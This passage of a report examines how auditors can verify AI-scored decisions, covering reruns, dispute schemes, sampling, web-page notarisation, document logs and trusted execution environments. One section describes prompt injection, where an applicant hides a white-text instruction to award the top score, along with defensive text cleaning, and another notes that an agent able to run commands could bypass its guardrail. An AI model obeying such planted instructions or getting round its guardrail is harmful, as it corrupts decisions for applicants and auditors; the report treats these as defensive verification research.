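*DiFR*'s second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes to produce each token. Each token has thousands of them, so the provider compresses them into a short fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers, using a random formula that the auditor also knows. The auditor computes the same fingerprint on their own copy of the model and measures the distance between the two. Comparing activations can detect a change in the model even when the chosen token is the same, and two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. The provider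 also can't save money by faking the fingerprints, because it would have to run the correct model to produce the correct ones.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, works similarly. For every 32 new tokens, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions, and packs them into a polynomial to save space. *DiFR* found that Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

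Neither fingerprint can show that the model wrote the text. Someone at the funder could type "66" into the output, run the correct model over the altered text and store the resulting activations. The fingerprints would then match. An auditor worried about altered scores also needs Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token.

### Leaving the reruns to challengers

Rerunning every decision at least doubles the computation if the auditor has to generate the text again. Dispute schemes, which are common on blockchains, avoid most of this extra computation by letting a result stand unless somebody challenges it. The provider publishes a commitment to the input and output and puts down a deposit. For a fixed period, anyone with the necessary files can rerun the model and challenge the result. If the provider loses the dispute, it forfeits the deposit, and the challenger may receive part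 of it.

The judge can settle the dispute by recomputing a single operation instead of rerunning the whole model. Arun and colleagues use the fact that a model's calculation is a long series of operations, each of which takes its inputs from earlier ones. If two parties start with the same weights and prompt but get different outputs, their results must first differ at some operation. Both parties send hashes of their intermediate results, and the judge looks for the first pair that doesn't match. The parties agree on that operation's inputs, so the judge can recompute it and see who is wrong. Arun and colleagues report that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

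With ordinary kernels, two honest parties could easily disagree at the first operation, which is why Gensyn built RepOps. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses tolerances instead. It measures how much honest results for each operation differ across GPU types, and a challenger has to find a result outside that range. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to one operation, a mathematical limit on rounding errors may settle it. If that limit is too loose, a small committee votes using the measured range. Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's output while staying within the tolerances. They succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts under the mathematical limit and in none under the measured range. Their system added 0.3% to the response time of a model with 8 billion parameters.

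All these schemes need at least one honest party who has the weights and does the rerun. In Verde, the client gives the same job to two or more providers and gets the right answer if any of them is honest. If they all return the same false answer, no dispute arises and the error goes undetected. This could happen if the providers rent machines in the same data centre and suffer the same fault. Under TAO, a false result becomes final if nobody challenges it in time, and the challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider.

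In EigenAI, a single honest rerun is enough to detect a false result, but a committee then decides by a two-thirds vote. The scheme therefore assumes that honest people control at least two-thirds of the money deposited by committee members. To keep prompts private, the committee decrypts and reruns them inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

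The deposit also has to be large enough. Suppose a provider gains G if a false result goes undetected and loses a deposit S if someone catches it. Cheating loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught is higher than G/(G + S). If a false settlement is worth $1 million to the provider and the deposit is $100,000, that chance has to be above 91%. A deposit of $9 million would lower the threshold to 10%.

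Dispute schemes suit prediction markets better than grants. A trader who has lost money has a good reason to rerun a public model on a public prompt. A rejected grant applicant also has a reason to rerun the decision, but she probably has no GPUs, and other people can't rerun it for her because her application is confidential. The period for challenges might also end before she receives her rejection. The funder would have to appoint a challenger, in effect an auditor.

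A rerun also can't settle a complaint that the model got the answer wrong, because a correctly performed rerun will repeat the mistake. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes letting token holders vote on such complaints, with more than a simple majority needed to overturn the AI's answer. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, Gensyn's formula requires 95% of the votes. This makes it very hard to overturn a correct answer, but it also lets anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes block the correction of a wrong one. The article cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. If voting power in Gensyn's scheme were equally concentrated, a single large holder might protect a false result.

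### Rerunning a sample

An auditor can also rerun only a random sample of the decisions. If a share f of the decisions is false, the chance of finding at least one false decision in k reruns is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1% of the decisions are false and the auditor reruns 300, the chance is about 95%.

| Share of false decisions | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
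| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of reruns needed is roughly three divided by f, however many decisions there are in total. This makes sampling very efficient for a bank that makes a million loan decisions a year and might be using the wrong model for 1% of them. It is much less useful for finding a single score falsified as a favour to a friend. If one of a funder's 400 scores is false, 300 reruns have only a 75% chance of including it.

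With only 400 applications, the auditor should rerun them all. At 10,000 tokens each, they contain 4 million tokens, and *DiFR* puts the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. The computation would probably cost less than $50, far less than the auditor's time.

The 95% figure holds only if the funder commits to all its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could correct those and leave the rest. The auditor must also pick at random. If the auditor always checks the ten highest scores, an official can alter the eleventh without being caught.

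A rerun must also detect false records reliably. If it detects one only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in k reruns falls to 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ, where f is the share of records that are false. With f = 1%, k = 300 and d = 50%, this is 78% instead of 95%. If rounding changes the result in 2% of honestly recorded decisions, 300 reruns will also produce about six false alarms, and the auditor has to investigate each one. Exactly repeatable arithmetic or a well-chosen tolerance can prevent these false alarms.

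Sampling helps the applicant only indirectly. If the auditor reruns 300 of 100,000 decisions and finds nothing wrong, there could still be something wrong with hers. A fair procedure would let anyone who appeals have their decision rerun in addition to the random sample.

Spot checks are useful even when nobody suspects fraud. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the software from choosing the most probable tokens, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The quality of the open model Kimi K2 also varied widely between the companies that served it. On one rough measure of tool use, some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version. A funder that rents its model could make bad decisions for weeks because of such a fault.

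### Checking without the weights or the hardware

If the funder uses a closed model, only the company that owns it can do these reruns. Outsiders can send questions to the service and study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested the main ways of doing this, mostly on open models, where the researchers could make the substitutions themselves.

Researchers trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier research had told different models apart this way with about 98% accuracy. But when the classifiers had to tell a model from a quantised copy of itself, their accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing.

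Asking the model to identify itself did little better. Models often named their family or developer, but their answers about their size or precision were unreliable. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name.

Another test collected many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checked statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. It could detect some substitutions if the provider used a different model for every request. When only 20% of the answers came from the substitute, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

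Standard tests for AI models weren't sensitive enough to distinguish a model from its quantised copy either. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

The best signal came from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. They are sensitive enough to reveal quantisation, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to release the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers the researchers listed, including Anthropic, did not release them.

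Even a perfect test of this kind would show only which model the service is running now, not which model scored the flood-sensor project several months ago or whether the funder copied the score correctly.

People who lack only the hardware can instead run an open model on someone else's computers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check that the provider ran the correct model, as long as encryption or a similar technique hides the prompt from the provider. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the real answer. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the correct model on all of them. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the provider's chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000.

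The user then compares the model's logits for the test tokens with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance. This comparison doesn't require a GPU. In the experiments, rounding changed these logits by a total of at most 10.9, while even one step of additional training changed them by at least 471, so there was a wide gap between results from honest and dishonest providers. The main drawback is that encrypting the prompt to hide it from the provider makes the model run much slower.

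*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-only test works reliably against a determined provider, and it favours running the model in a trusted execution environment. In its measurements, this reduced the output of a server handling 64 simultaneous requests by less than 3%. The provider has to adopt the necessary hardware, and the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. The paper also mentions cryptographic proofs, but notes that they require a great deal of extra computation for large models.

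## Showing where the evidence came from and whether any was left out

A rerun uses the recorded inputs, so it can reproduce a score exactly even if the score was based on a forged letter. Suppose the flood-sensor application included a letter in which a city agrees to install fifty of the sensors. The funder wants to know whether the city really wrote the letter, and the applicant wants to know whether the model received it.

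### What a signature proves

The city's digital signature would show the funder that the city signed the letter and that nobody has changed it since. It would also show this to any third party, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) gives some of these signatures legal force. If an organisation uses a "qualified electronic seal", the law presumes that the data is intact and comes from that organisation.

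The law doesn't presume that the content is true. The city may have no budget for the sensors, or the official who signed may have had no authority to promise anything. The city may also have withdrawn its offer a month later in a second letter, which the applicant left out. Both letters would have valid signatures, but the funder would see only the first.

### Why a web page carries no proof

Much of the evidence for automated decisions comes from websites, which rarely sign their pages. If the funder requires applicants to have £20,000 of their own for the project, the applicant could send a screenshot of her bank's website, but screenshots are easy to forge. According to CTech, an Israeli journalist whose report on a missile strike affected a bet received a fake screenshot of an email exchange in which he appeared to promise a correction.

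Her browser does have good evidence that the page came from the bank. It connects through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". The connection starts with a handshake, in which the bank proves its identity with a digital signature and the two computers agree on secret session keys. The bank then calculates a tag from the content and a session key for everything it sends, and attaches it. The browser recalculates the tag, and a match shows that the content came from someone who has the key.

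Only the bank and the applicant have the key. The applicant knows she didn't write the page, so the bank must have. But the funder can't rule out that she wrote "balance: £50,000" and calculated a correct tag for it. The bank's signature doesn't rule this out either, because it covers the handshake and not the pages that follow.

Websites could sign their pages, for example with a modified version of TLS that Allen and colleagues mention. But every website would have to adopt it, and websites could refuse to sign information they didn't want their users to pass on.

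### Proving what a website sent

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, found a way to get this proof without the website's cooperation. They keep part of the session key from the user until she has handed over the encrypted page. For the bank balance, the procedure would be:

1. The applicant and the funder carry out the handshake together, and the bank sees them as a single customer. The bank picks a secret number b and sends b·G, where G is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. The applicant picks a, the funder picks f, and she sends the bank (a + f)·G. The shared secret is b·(a + f)·G, which equals a·(b·G) + f·(b·G). She can calculate only the first part and the funder only the second.
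2. From these two parts, they work out the session keys with a technique that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Each ends up with half of the key that produces the tags.
3. She requests her account page. The funder helps to calculate the tag for her request but doesn't see her password.
4. She sends the funder the bank's encrypted reply. She can't have altered it, because she couldn't have made a valid tag.
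5. The funder gives her its half of the key, and she checks the bank's tag.
6. She reveals the line with her balance, or gives a zero-knowledge proof that the balance is at least £20,000 without revealing the amount.

Revealing only part of a page makes it possible to cheat. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a bank customer sends customer service a message containing the text "balance: $5000" and then opens his messages. The bank's server sends him that text, so he can prove it came from the bank and present it as his account balance. To prevent this, the proof must also show where on the page the text appeared, for instance in the account balance field.

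When the two parties were in Ohio and Oregon, the 2019 prototype took about 13 seconds for preparation, then 2.9 seconds for the handshake and 2.5 seconds for a request. The zero-knowledge proofs took another 4 to 13 seconds.

TLSNotary, an open-source project backed by the Ethereum Foundation, uses the same basic idea. The funder can act as the helper, or the applicant can use an independent notary. The notary signs a commitment to the page's content and the website's identity without seeing the page, according to TLSNotary's *Introduction*. The applicant can then show the signed record to several funders and black out different parts for each.

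A notary that conspires with the applicant can certify a page that the bank never sent, because together they hold the whole key. Requiring records from several notaries makes this harder. A funder that acts as the notary doesn't have to trust anybody else, but an auditor who checks the decision later has to trust the funder. Evidence for an appeal should therefore come from a notary that neither side controls.

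TLSNotary also has a faster proxy mode, similar to an earlier proposal by Zhang and colleagues. The applicant's connection runs through the helper's computer, which records the encrypted traffic but can't read it. Afterwards, she proves in zero knowledge that her session keys fit the recorded traffic. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that an attacker who hijacks the connection between the helper and the website could substitute a fake server. Some websites also block requests from data centres, where the helper's computer is likely to be.

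TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two modes for a small request and a 2-kilobyte reply, using simulated connections:

| Connection | Shared-key mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

The shared-key mode is slower mainly because the user has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection to the website begins. At 5 megabits per second, the upload alone takes 52 seconds. Running the software in a browser added about a second or less in these tests.

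Waiting 15 seconds is no obstacle for a grant application, so the funder can use the safer mode. Compatibility is a bigger problem, because TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, the older of the two versions in common use. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops TLSNotary, lists its work on version 1.3 as paused.

A prediction market usually needs information from public pages. Allen and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement for such pages, in which a committee of independent servers fetches the information and combines their answers. Trusted hardware can also fetch a page and sign the result.

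### Photographs and dates

C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies signatures to photographs, video and other media. A camera or editing program records details such as the device and any edits, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record. If the applicant sends a photograph of her prototype, the funder can check whether anyone has altered it since the last signature. But the prototype in the photograph could be an empty box, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery, because many programs delete the record when they save or upload a file.

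RFC 3161 is the usual protocol for trusted timestamps. A file can be much older than its timestamp, so a recent timestamp on the city's letter wouldn't show that the city's offer still stands. Timestamps matter for web pages because the content may change an hour later.

### Genuine sources, disputed results

In two prediction markets that Hall mentions in an article for a16z crypto, traders objected to the result even though the evidence came from the agreed source.

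One Polymarket bet was about whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November 2025. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, the answer was "Yes" if any part of a certain intersection turned red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, even if Russia later lost the intersection. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened, and the advance disappeared after the bet settled. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

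In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute apologised and confirmed that the edit was unauthorised. It didn't say who made the edit or why.

A notarised copy of the false map would have passed every check. The copy wouldn't have identified ISW directly, because the map is on ArcGIS, a mapping platform that many organisations use, so the verifier would have had to check the page's full address, not just the website's name.

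Timestamped copies of the map could have shown, though, whether the edit came before the market's deadline of 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 15 November. According to 404 Media, the map showed the town as captured shortly before 10:48 UTC that day, which was early morning in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the following night. If the edit came after the deadline, even the false map didn't justify a "Yes".

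ISW now adds a note to the map while its staff are editing, and another when the day's version is final. A contract could count only final versions, which would give the staff time to notice a false edit before anyone gets paid.

Hall's other case is about the end of a US government shutdown. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) didn't update its website until the 13th. Polymarket's rules used the date of OPM's announcement, so traders who had bet on the 12th lost. *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that the odds for the 12th peaked at 97% before the signing, then fell to 72% by 11 pm and 1% at midnight.

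Polymarket applied its rule correctly and put up a banner telling traders to read it, though Hall treats the case as a failure of the source. The rule was about when an office would announce the end of the shutdown, but many traders were betting on when the shutdown would end, so better evidence from the OPM page wouldn't have helped them.

In a more recent case, somebody may have tampered with the measurement itself. Temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris suddenly jumped on two evenings in April 2026, and France's weather service filed a police complaint about tampering. Polymarket used the readings to settle bets, and the two contracts had attracted about $1.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Weather enthusiasts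 speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) was published.

If the sensor had signed its false readings, the signatures would still have been valid. A committee of servers that all used this sensor would also have agreed on the wrong temperature. Other evidence, such as a sudden drop in humidity at the same time, showed that the readings were false. Polymarket switched to the sensor at another airport, which someone could presumably tamper with in the same way. Using the middle value from three weather stations would be safer, because one false reading can't push the result outside the range of the other two.

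### Documents that go missing

The applicant uploads seven files, and the fifth is the city's letter. To show later that the model received all of them, the funder can number each file when it arrives, record the number and the file's hash in an append-only log, and send the applicant a signed receipt. If the record of the model's input lists only files 1 to 4, 6 and 7, an auditor can see that file 5 is missing and use its logged hash to confirm that it was the letter. Without the numbers, the auditor would see six valid hashes and have no reason to expect a seventh.

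If someone drops the last of an application's seven numbered files, the remaining numbers still run from 1 to 6 without a gap. The log therefore also needs a closing entry that records the total number of files.

The applicant can check that her file is in the log without downloading all of it. Bicakci recommends building the log as a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. In a log with 4,000 entries, 12 hashes are enough to prove that her file is included. The funder could still show her one version of the log and the auditor another, so she and the auditor have to compare their final hashes.

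Someone could also remove a paragraph from a file instead of the whole file. An auditor can detect this using the two hashes in Bicakci's system, by cleaning the original again and comparing the result with the second hash. This works if the cleaning software always produces the same text from the same file. Bicakci notes that an insider could still hide an omission by compromising the intake log, which is outside the secure hardware.

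If the upload software loses the letter before numbering it, the next file becomes number 5 and the log looks the same as if nobody had sent the letter. The applicant can prove the loss only with her own evidence, so she should check before the deadline that she has a receipt for every file. Her receipts don't protect her if the funder asks an expert for an opinion, receives a favourable one and deletes it, because she never knew it existed. The expert would need a receipt too, or the rules could require a fixed number of opinions so that a missing one is noticeable.

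An applicant can also leave things out. She could notarise the account that holds her savings and not the one with her debts, or borrow £20,000 for a day and notarise her account page that evening. DECO lets the verifier, here the funder, decide which page she has to open. To rule out a one-day loan, the funder could ask for her average balance over the past six months. But it can't ask about an account at a bank it doesn't know she uses.

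### Agents that choose their own evidence

The problem is harder when an AI agent looks for evidence itself, as an AI judge with web access would. The agent might write a search query, get ten results, open three and perhaps search again. A useful log would contain every query, the full list of results, the pages the agent opened and the exact text that reached the model. The software that runs the searches should write this log, because the model's summary of its research might leave something out.

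With such a log, an auditor can see that the agent ignored seven results and can read them. The log doesn't contain pages that the search engine failed to list or that a better query would have found. The auditor can try other queries, but search results change, and a page published after the decision couldn't have influenced it. The decision-maker should therefore keep timestamped copies of everything the agent received, including the lists of results.

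It could also fix the queries or sources in advance, which shifts the choice of evidence from the agent to whoever writes the queries. Traders can at least inspect fixed queries before they bet, but an agent restricted to them might miss the report that settles the question.

### Instructions hidden in a submission

A document can be authentic and complete and still corrupt the decision. An applicant might add an instruction to give the highest score, written in white text on a white background. Human readers don't see it, but software extracts it from the PDF with the rest of the text. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the funder's instructions and the application as one sequence of tokens and may follow an instruction from either part.

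None of the authenticity checks would stop this, because the applicant did send the file, its hash matches, and an exact rerun gives the same inflated score. But if she signed the file, she can't easily claim that someone at the funder added the sentence.

Bicakci proposes using software to clean every submission before the model reads it. The software checks the visible text, comments, metadata, hidden layers and revision history, and keeps only the readable text and section headings. It removes invisible characters and looks for phrases that resemble instructions to an evaluator. It lists everything suspicious in a report kept with the decision record, so an auditor can see what it found and removed.

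Cleaning can also remove legitimate content. Some of the invisible characters on Bicakci's list have ordinary uses, for example in Persian spelling. A proposal for research on prompt injection would naturally contain examples of it. If the software keeps only text, the model won't see a photograph of the prototype or a chart of its test results. The report on what the software removed therefore protects honest applicants too, as long as they or an auditor can read it.

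Bicakci accepts that fixed rules will miss new tricks. A second AI model could look for suspicious passages, but somebody has to check that model too. Agents that search the web face a greater risk, because the hidden instruction can be on a page written by someone with no connection to the applicant.

### Which keys to trust

To check the city's letter, the funder needs the city's public key and a reason to believe it belongs to the city, because anybody can create a pair of keys and put the city's name on them. Usually a certificate authority, a company or public body that checks identities, signs a certificate linking the key to a name. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. But a website's certificate usually confirms only its domain name, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a name that looks like a bank's.

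| Evidence | Whose key the verifier needs | What the key's holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed letter | The city's | Sign something untrue |
| Notarised web page | The notary's | Help the user to invent a page |
| Signed photograph | The camera's or editing program's | Sign a staged or altered picture |
| Timestamp | The timestamping authority's | Give a false date |
| Intake log | The log operator's | Show people different versions |

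Keys can also be stolen. If a thief takes the city's key in June and the city then cancels it, a letter dated March could be real, or the thief could have written it in July and backdated it. An independent timestamp from March would show that the signed letter existed before the theft, so the funder should get a timestamp for every signed document when it arrives, while the key is still valid.

The applicant can't judge most of these keys herself. An app on her phone can check the signatures, but its developer decides which keys it accepts. The auditor can examine the keys properly, and should record which ones he relied on in case someone later finds that a key was stolen. The funder can help both of them by using the call for applications to name the notaries and certificate authorities it accepts, so applicants can get the right kind of proof before the deadline.

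## Trusted execution environments and signed receipts

To rerun the flood-sensor decision, an auditor needs the weights and a GPU, and must allow for rounding differences. If the funder had run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the auditor could check the original run on an ordinary computer instead of repeating it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from whoever controls the computer. Normally, that person can read and change everything in the computer's memory. A processor with a TEE encrypts the protected program's memory and keeps the key in its own circuits, so other software on the machine can read only scrambled data (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). Intel's early version, SGX, had little memory and needed specially written programs. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine,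 a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run ordinary AI software.

The auditor can't look inside a TEE either. He needs evidence of which program was running, and remote attestation provides it.

### What the processor measures and signs

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This happens in stages, and each stage updates the result: m′ = H(m ‖ s), where m is the hash so far and s is the hash of the next piece of software. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
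2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that he has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result as σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce). An old statement would contain the wrong nonce, so nobody can pass it off as new.
4. The verifier checks the signature. A chain of certificates leads from the key to the chip's maker, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
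5. He compares the measurement with a published reference value. If the two match, the machine started with the approved software.

The processor's signed statement identifies the software but not the score it produced. To connect the two, the software creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE and gives the public key to the processor, which includes it in the statement. The private key never leaves the TEE, so any record signed with it must come from the attested software. If the record contains the hash of a score of 61, the auditor can detect if someone changes the 61 to a 66.

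Rounding differences don't matter here, because nobody has to repeat the run. But the funder has to set everything up before it scores the applications, so it can't get an attestation for decisions it made last year on an ordinary server.

### Adding the GPU

A GPU has its own processor cores and memory, which the CPU's TEE doesn't protect. If the attestation covers only the CPU, the approved software may be running on the CPU while an unprotected GPU does most of the model's arithmetic. Someone who controls the machine might then be able to read the application or interfere with the calculation.

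Nvidia's H100 GPU can therefore attest too, using its own secret key, certificate chain and a measurement of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. When the protected virtual machine starts, it requests the GPU's attestation, and the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted connection. The verifier receives the CPU and GPU attestations together. A draft standard at the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, requires a device like this to give evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration.

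Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a setup where only the GPU can decrypt the prompt and weights, and the CPU passes on data it can't read. The GPU's debugging and performance-measuring features have to be off during the run, because they could reveal what it is doing.

The largest models don't fit on a single GPU, so the auditor needs an attestation from every GPU running the model. The connections between the GPUs also need protection.

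### Why the source code has to be open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the funder registers a hash and keeps the program secret, a match would show that the funder ran the registered program, but that program could add ten points to every application from a favoured university. Someone independent has to read the source code to check for rules like this.

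The verifier also has to confirm that the source code produces the program with the published hash. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date or uses a newer version of a library. A reproducible build keeps these details constant so that anyone can produce an identical file. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds aren't yet the norm. Many developers instead use a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it made the file from a particular version of the code, but the verifier then has to trust that service.

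The weights can stay secret, because a hash is enough to identify them and the auditor would learn little from reading billions of numbers. The auditor does have to read the rubric, but it can be kept secret from applicants.

The measurement must also cover every setting that affects the result. If the funder's program reads the temperature from a file that the processor doesn't measure, an official can change the temperature without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits, a security company, stressed gaps like this as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI processing, according to Gloria Z. Weights often load after start-up because they are so large, in which case the measured software must hash them itself and stop if the hash is wrong.

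The start-up measurement doesn't change if an attacker breaks into the program after it has started. Checking the software continuously would help, but *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, acknowledges that this "remains largely undefined".

### A design for grant evaluation

In April 2026, Bicakci proposed a system that applies these techniques to grants. It has four parties: the applicant, the agency that awards the grants, the model provider, and an auditor or appeals board. If the agency runs an open model itself, it is also the model provider. Bicakci hasn't published a prototype or any measurements.

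He lists six threats:

| Threat | How the design responds |
|---|---|
| An applicant writes for the model instead of doing good science | Applicants can't see the model or the rubric |
| An application contains hidden instructions | Software cleans the text first |
| Someone changes the score after the run | The TEE signs the output before it leaves |
| The wrong model or rubric runs, by mistake or on purpose | The measurement doesn't match the approved one |
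| Someone removes part of the application | The record contains hashes of the original and the cleaned text |
| The cloud company reads the weights or rubric | The TEE encrypts its memory |

The cleaning software runs outside the TEE and logs both hashes. The TEE then starts, and the processor measures the program, weights, rubric, prompt template and important settings. The TEE checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, adds the prompt and rubric, and runs the model. The output contains a score for each part of the rubric, written reasons, an uncertainty estimate, a list of weaknesses, and points for the human reviewers to check.

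The TEE then puts together what Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle:

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ‖ Sign(E)

H_orig is the hash of the original file and H_can is the hash of the cleaned text. H_I covers everything the model received, including the prompt and rubric. O is the output and H_O is its hash. M is the measurement, A is the processor's signed attestation, and τ is a timestamp from an outside authority. The bundle B consists of E and the TEE's signature on E.

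Anyone who has the bundle, the list of approved hashes and the chip maker's certificates can make five checks:

1. The processor's signature is valid and leads back to the chip's maker.
2. The measurement matches the approved model, rubric and prompt.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The original file's hash matches the file in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

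The flood-sensor applicant can improve on the fourth check by hashing her own copy of the PDF. If all five checks succeed, she knows that the approved model and rubric produced the 61 and that nobody changed it afterwards.

But if the cleaning software lost the table with her work plan, all five checks would still pass. The auditor would notice the loss only if he also repeated the cleaning.

The bundle has a similar gap. Bicakci wants it to include the cleaning software's report on suspicious content, but his list of the bundle's contents includes neither the report nor a hash of it. Someone at the agency could therefore rewrite the report without affecting the signature. Adding the report's hash to the bundle would solve this.

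The bundle also doesn't record how many times the model has scored the same application. Since the log is outside the TEE, an official could log only the run he likes, unless the approved software uses a seed that nobody at the agency can choose.

Bicakci says that remote attestation doesn't certify that the model made a good decision. A biased model or a foolish rubric would still produce valid bundles. He therefore leaves the final decision to a human panel, which sees the bundle along with the original application and records any disagreement with the model. In the flood-sensor case, no person reviews applications that score below 65, so the funder would have to change its procedure to follow this design.

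### What working prototypes cost

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a related problem. An AI developer may not want to share its weights with an auditor, who may not want to share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them. In the prototype, both check the TEE's attestation and then send the TEE their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

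When somebody later uses the model, another TEE confirms that it has loaded the tested model and signs a statement linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer. A grant applicant's record could then point to an independent test of the secret model that scored her application.

The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which ran on CPUs only. To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and rounded its weights to four bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

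| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE with 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 CPU cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 CPU cores, no TEE, same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no TEE, unrounded weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the TEE than on the same number of cores without one. Each token cost more than twice as much, mainly because the TEE needed a larger machine. Using a CPU instead of a GPU made a far bigger difference. At these average speeds, scoring 400 applications of 10,000 tokens each would take 25 days and cost about $230 in the TEE, compared with five and a half hours and about $5 on the GPU.

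Schnabl and colleagues estimated that the overhead could be as low as five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured a far smaller performance loss on such hardware, less than 3%. The attestation itself would therefore add little overhead if the funder's model fits on suitable GPUs.

*Attestable Audits* also lets a developer test a rounded copy of a model and then offer users the original. The TEE can prove that the copy came from the original, but the two may behave differently. In the experiments, the rounded copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the original 58.9%, although they also ran with different context sizes.

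*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a developer keeps an agent secret but claims it uses a public safety filter, or guardrail. Most of the team works at the company Sahara AI. In their system, the processor measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, and the developer then loads the agent into that program. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the program, which obtains an attestation containing a hash of the user's message and the response.

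The TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check, so a phone could check one easily. The server cost less than $5 a day, though this was 18.5 times as much as a typical small server that could run the agent without a TEE. When the researchers changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response, the check detected the change every time.

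They warn against treating a successful check as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find harmful responses it misses. And if the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail completely.

The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an API, so the model ran outside the TEE. The attested program can confirm that it contacted the real API, but not which model answered. This arrangement could still help a funder that rents a closed model. If the funder ran its own software in a TEE, an auditor could confirm the exact prompt, the text of the application and the answer. The software could also count the requests for each application. The funder would have to rely on the provider's word only about the model.

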